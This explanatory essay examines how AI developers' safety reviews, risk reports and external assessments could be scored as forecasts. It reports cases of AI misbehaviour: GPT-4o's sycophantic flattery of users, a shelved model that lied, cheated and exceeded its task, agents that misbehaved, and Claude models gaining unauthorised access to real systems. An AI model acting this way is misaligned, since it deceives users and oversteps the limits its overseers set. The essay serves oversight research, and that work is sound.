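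Estimating the direction of an effect was much easier than estimating its size. In Freeciv, the researchers revealed one true fact about the future and asked the models to revise their forecasts of another event. When the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time, but by the wrong amount, and on average the revisions did not improve their scores. For the developer's five held products, everyone agrees that a hold lowers the risk, but whether the holds gained $7.5 million or lost $4.2 million depends entirely on how much they lowered it.

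Models also overestimated the probability of rare events. For events in a city simulator with an average true probability of 1.5 per cent, their average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 per cent. Some of this gap arose because the researchers used the answers to pick out the rare events. But if an assessor asked a model how likely a held product was to cause an incident and got a similar overestimate, the assessor could credit the reviewer with preventing a disaster that was never likely.

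Low scores do not always mean bad judgement, because the replays start from the complete state of the game but the models see only a written report. Lee and colleagues also note that their simulators are simpler than the real world and probably appear in the models' training data. Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to expect people who reason well about simulated worlds to do better in the real one.

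There is some evidence that forecasting errors found in simulations also occur with real data. In the game Freeciv, the models set the upper end of their forecasts too low. Outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the forecasts' 75th percentile in 56 per cent of cases, when they should have done so in at most 25 per cent. With historical American measles figures, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded it in 82 per cent of cases. Nobody has yet shown that correcting such an error in a simulation also corrects it in real-world forecasts.

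A safety team could use the same method on a narrower scale. The accounting company could simulate its payment system thousands of times with all 40,000 customers and thousands more with 2,000, then score the reviewer's forecasts of 12 and 3 per cent against the results, without paying any real supplier twice. But *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* cites earlier warnings that such inferences often depend on unchecked assumptions. A simulator built before the release would include only the kinds of failure its builders had thought of, and the reviewer may have objected because of one they had missed.

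## What can be scored in AI developers' safety reviews

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, although some of its testers had misgivings. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. A week after the launch, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how the company had decided to release the update.

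The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update based only on these comments, then released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Nobody can score the testers' misgivings as a forecast. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI paraphrased their comments after the outcome, without dates or probabilities, and wrote that they "were hinting at something important". The phrase "slightly off" would fit a curt model as well as a flattering one, so only a reader who already knows about the flattery would find it there. A tester could have written a forecast that would have had a clear answer within days, such as "There is a 25 per cent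 chance that we withdraw or patch this update within two weeks because of how it treats users."

The testers did not change the release decision, so they added no value to it. Following their advice would have spared users several days of a badly behaved model, but it would also have delayed an update that might have been fine. On the day OpenAI published its explanation, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake appeared to be giving the automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' judgment. He may be right, but he already knew that the update had gone badly.

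To judge the testers fairly, we would need to know how often they had similar misgivings about updates that went well. OpenAI wrote that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and that internal experts spend significant time with each new model before launch. It did not report what the testers thought of the other updates. If they felt that something was off every time, their doubts about the April update mean very little. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence. If the five include the April update and the testers doubted only that one, a single doubt assigned at random would have had a one in five chance of matching their record.

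The missing comments also matter for OpenAI's remedy, a promise to block launches based on qualitative signals even when user trials look good. Suppose one update in 20 is bad and testers always dislike it. If they also dislike 2 of the 19 good ones, the new rule holds back three updates to stop one bad one. If they dislike 10 of the good ones, it holds back 11. OpenAI may have privately checked how often testers dislike good updates, but it cited only one failure when it defended the rule in public.

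### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI made the opposite choice in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's deception and overreach. The company had planned to launch the model in October, which is rough evidence of what it would have done without its internal tests, so the tests probably changed the decision.

The evidence is rough because the plan to launch in October may always have depended on the tests going well. A decision sealed before the tests would have settled whether it did. It is also unclear whose advice mattered, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether the testers recommended shelving the model, whether the Safety Advisory Group agreed, or whether anyone argued for a release with tighter safeguards.

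OpenAI may have given up less than usual by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, pointed out that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so customers already had something new. But people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, which would have made it more valuable, and also more dangerous if it ignored the limits of its task.

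GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, is a different model from the one OpenAI shelved, so it can't show what harm OpenAI avoided. But OpenAI could still ask its reviewers to forecast how often the shelved model will exceed its instructions, then run it in a sealed test environment. According to Ray, Saachi Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe during internal work as well as after release. If staff kept using the shelved model internally, that use would also provide some outcomes to score.

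The GPT-4o testers may even have influenced this decision. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches, and promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking one. Less than 17 months later, it withheld a model partly because of deception. If the promise led to the hold, the testers' misgivings affected a later model. But OpenAI might have become stricter even if the GPT-4o update had gone well. According to NPR, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had shaken the field before the September decision. A dated record of the rule that blocked the launch, and of why OpenAI adopted it, would help to choose between these explanations.

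### Agreement for different reasons

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reviews them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, into numbered claims. It argues, for example, that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Its headings also use "somewhat unlikely", "likely" and "somewhat likely". Breaking the argument into claims is good practice, because a reviewer can dispute one without rejecting the rest. But readers may disagree about what these five terms mean, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did about a single phrase.

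On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review came out three months after the date it assessed, so it could not have changed how Anthropic used those models in the meantime. No public evidence links it to a changed decision about a later model.

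If an assessor scored only the overall conclusions, Anthropic and METR would tie, whatever happened. But their reasons lead to different predictions. If alignment training and safeguards keep the risk low, it could stay low as models improve, but if limited ability is the reason, the risk should rise as soon as the models become more capable. The table restates METR's judgements as forecasts that somebody could check within months. Its probabilities and cut-offs are invented, and METR could replace them with its own.

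| METR's judgement | A forecast that could test it |
|---|---|
| The models' capabilities are limited | 80% that the July models complete fewer than 10 of 100 set tasks that require secretly working against the developer |
| Anthropic's monitoring is weaker than the public evidence suggests | 75% that the monitors flag fewer than 70 of 100 staged examples of misbehaviour |
| Anthropic's methods might not reveal a higher risk | 60% that its assessors miss a deliberately implanted aim in at least one of three test models |
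| The risk of catastrophic harm is low | None that would give a useful answer soon |

Scoring the third forecast would require an exercise like the one in which Anthropic's teams searched for a hidden objective. The conclusion in the last row matters most, but years without a catastrophe would barely test it. Good scores on the other three forecasts would at least be a reason to trust METR's account of why the risk is low.

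Another of METR's findings is close to a forecast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it "plausible" that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. "Plausible" could mean 10 per cent or 60. The threshold can also change, and Anthropic's August report lists an updated version among the changes since the previous report. A scorable forecast would have to quote the version in force when it was made, or the developer could settle the question by rewriting the threshold.

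In its review of the previous report, from February, METR took particular care to separate the evidence Anthropic had presented from evidence that arrived later. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Reassuring evidence, including METR's own tests, arrived after the model's release. METR therefore judged the conclusion right but the original argument for it inadequate. Someone who checked only whether the model had caused a catastrophe would have missed the problems with the argument.

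METR also keeps its original reviews public beside the updated ones, so readers can see what it thought before Anthropic responded. METR (2026) did this for another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, with separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March and an appendix listing the differences.

### What embedded assessors may publish

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. OpenAI followed in November with its four assessors, each with an agreed scope. The table compares three of the arrangements.

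| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; they must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with an employee it has not pre-approved | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
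| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |

The details of METR's arrangement come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

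The limit on what Transluce can publish about internal models could distort the public record more than any redaction. Suppose Transluce warns about two models, and OpenAI releases one and shelves the other. Transluce can publish only its warning about the released model, although the other warning may be the one that changed a decision. An outsider who counted the published warnings would conclude that OpenAI ignores Transluce. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so someone outside the management could keep a full count.

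Dissent is also hard to publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research as saying it cannot publish what it learns in discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes. But an engineer who tells an assessor "I objected, and my manager overruled me" may be the only source. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the account, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was an ignored warning.

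Deeper access can lead to heavier redaction, because the assessor sees more secrets. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither. METR saw much more for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

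A developer that redacts the reasoning in a safety review could usually leave in a forecast such as "a 30 per cent chance of an unauthorised break-out by 31 March", because it reveals little about how a model works. Outsiders could then score the forecast without seeing the reasons for it, but they couldn't tell whether the assessor had reasoned well or been lucky.

Delayed publication also makes forecasts harder to verify. OpenAI's terms include disclosure periods, and it can ask assessors to postpone publication. If a forecast about events up to 31 March appears in May, readers have only the assessor's word that it came before the outcome. The assessor could prove the date by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast on the day they make it. None of the announced terms mentions such a deposit.

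Some of the terms improve on a typical safety log. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether an assessor missed a danger or was not allowed to look for it.

Claims about what embedded assessors would achieve need the same scrutiny as any other counterfactual. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The timing makes this convincing, but it doesn't show that an embedded team would have caught the problem. Apollo also has an interest in the answer because it was seeking that kind of work. OpenAI could test the idea by giving a team records from before the incident, mixed with records from uneventful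 projects, and asking which looked dangerous.

### Incidents without a denominator

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own. The list helps people learn how agents go wrong, but it contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents misbehave. Nineteen incidents would be far more alarming in a thousand tasks than in a billion. The list also can't show whether reviewers had raised more doubts about the agents that misbehaved than about the others.

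Anthropic has published how many transcripts it searched for security incidents, as well as how many incidents it found. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found the fourth in a set the search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

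An incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The larger search included many transcripts in which a break-in was impossible, so the smaller one is a better guide to how Claude behaves when it has the opportunity. Anyone comparing two developers' incident rates would have to check that both counted opportunities the same way.

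The wider search also found all four known incidents again, which is a little evidence of its reliability. With only four incidents, the 95 per cent interval for its catch rate runs from about 40 to 100 per cent. Anthropic also knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search. Planting a few hundred staged incidents among the transcripts would give a much better estimate.

### A delay worth two or three days

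On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

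This is an unusually good counterfactual claim because the forecasters gave a number before anyone knew the result. But no observation could directly confirm it, because nobody will see when dangerous capabilities would have arrived without the pause. Suppose researchers could replay history, and the arrival date varied with a standard deviation of one year. They would need about 230,000 replays with the pause, and as many without it, to reliably detect a shift of three days.

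Parts of the estimate are easier to test. A shift of 2 to 3 days from a six-week pause means that only about 5 to 7 per cent of the lost time carries through. The forecasters could separately predict when training starts, how much smaller-scale research Anthropic completes during the pause, whether rival developers change their plans, and how late the finished model is compared with Anthropic's earlier schedule. Anthropic would have to deposit that schedule now to allow the comparison. If the model came out six weeks late and rivals slowed down too, the estimate would look too low.

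The median can also understate the effect by a lot. Suppose the pause has a 90 per cent chance of delaying dangerous capabilities by 2 days and a 10 per cent chance of delaying them by the full 42. The median delay is 2 days, but the value of the decision depends on the average, which is 6 days.

A pause can be worthwhile even if it causes no long delay. Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment, and fixing a weakness may reduce the risk no matter how soon the next model arrives. To test that benefit, Anthropic could list the weaknesses it intends to fix by January and ask an embedded assessor to check the fixes before training starts.

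### What developers write down

No major developer appears to publish its reviewers' dissents, numerical forecasts of incidents, or what its managers had planned to do before a release review. OpenAI, for example, does not seem to publish how often its leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Some developers may keep such records privately and not say so for fear of lawsuits.

Developers make general claims about assessors' influence. In a post about external testing, OpenAI (2025) describes how outside assessments have shaped its release decisions. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it reports assessors' findings in the documents published with its models "where possible and relevant". Neither statement shows how many decisions would have been different without the assessors.

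Anthropic has come closest to publishing an internal critique. Bowman, Wagner et al. (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with a review by two colleagues, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and another by METR. Because the reviewers are named, readers can follow their judgement over time. The reviews would be even more informative if each included a few numerical forecasts.

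California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires less than a useful log would contain. When large developers release new frontier models, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers. That channel should produce dated records of some dissents, but it is not meant for ordinary disagreements about a release.

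The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign it promise to tell the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. They also describe how they decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators informed the decision. The conditions are similar to a safety log's entry on what would change the reviewer's mind. Neither the act nor the code requires developers to report a probability, a reviewer's dissent from a release or a manager's prior choice.

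| What a fair score needs | Nearest public record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's choice before the advice | GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October launch | Whether the plan depended on the tests |
| A numerical forecast with a deadline | Anthropic's graded claims, such as "very unlikely" | Numbers, dates and events that a stranger could check |
| The reviewer's dissent in the original words | OpenAI's summary of the GPT-4o testers' misgivings | The dated comments |
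| Reviews of releases that went well | The other major GPT-4o updates | What the testers thought of them |
| Earlier versions that nobody can alter | METR's original and updated reviews | Evidence that developers redacted |
| A count of opportunities for an incident | Anthropic's transcript search | The search's catch rate |
| The assessor's limits | Transluce's promised list of access requests | Findings about internal-only models |
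| The result of the option not taken | None | What GPT-6.1 Astra would have done |

Developers could fill most of these gaps from files they already have or forms they could start using at the next release. Even perfect records would not close the last gap, though tests of the shelved model could narrow it.
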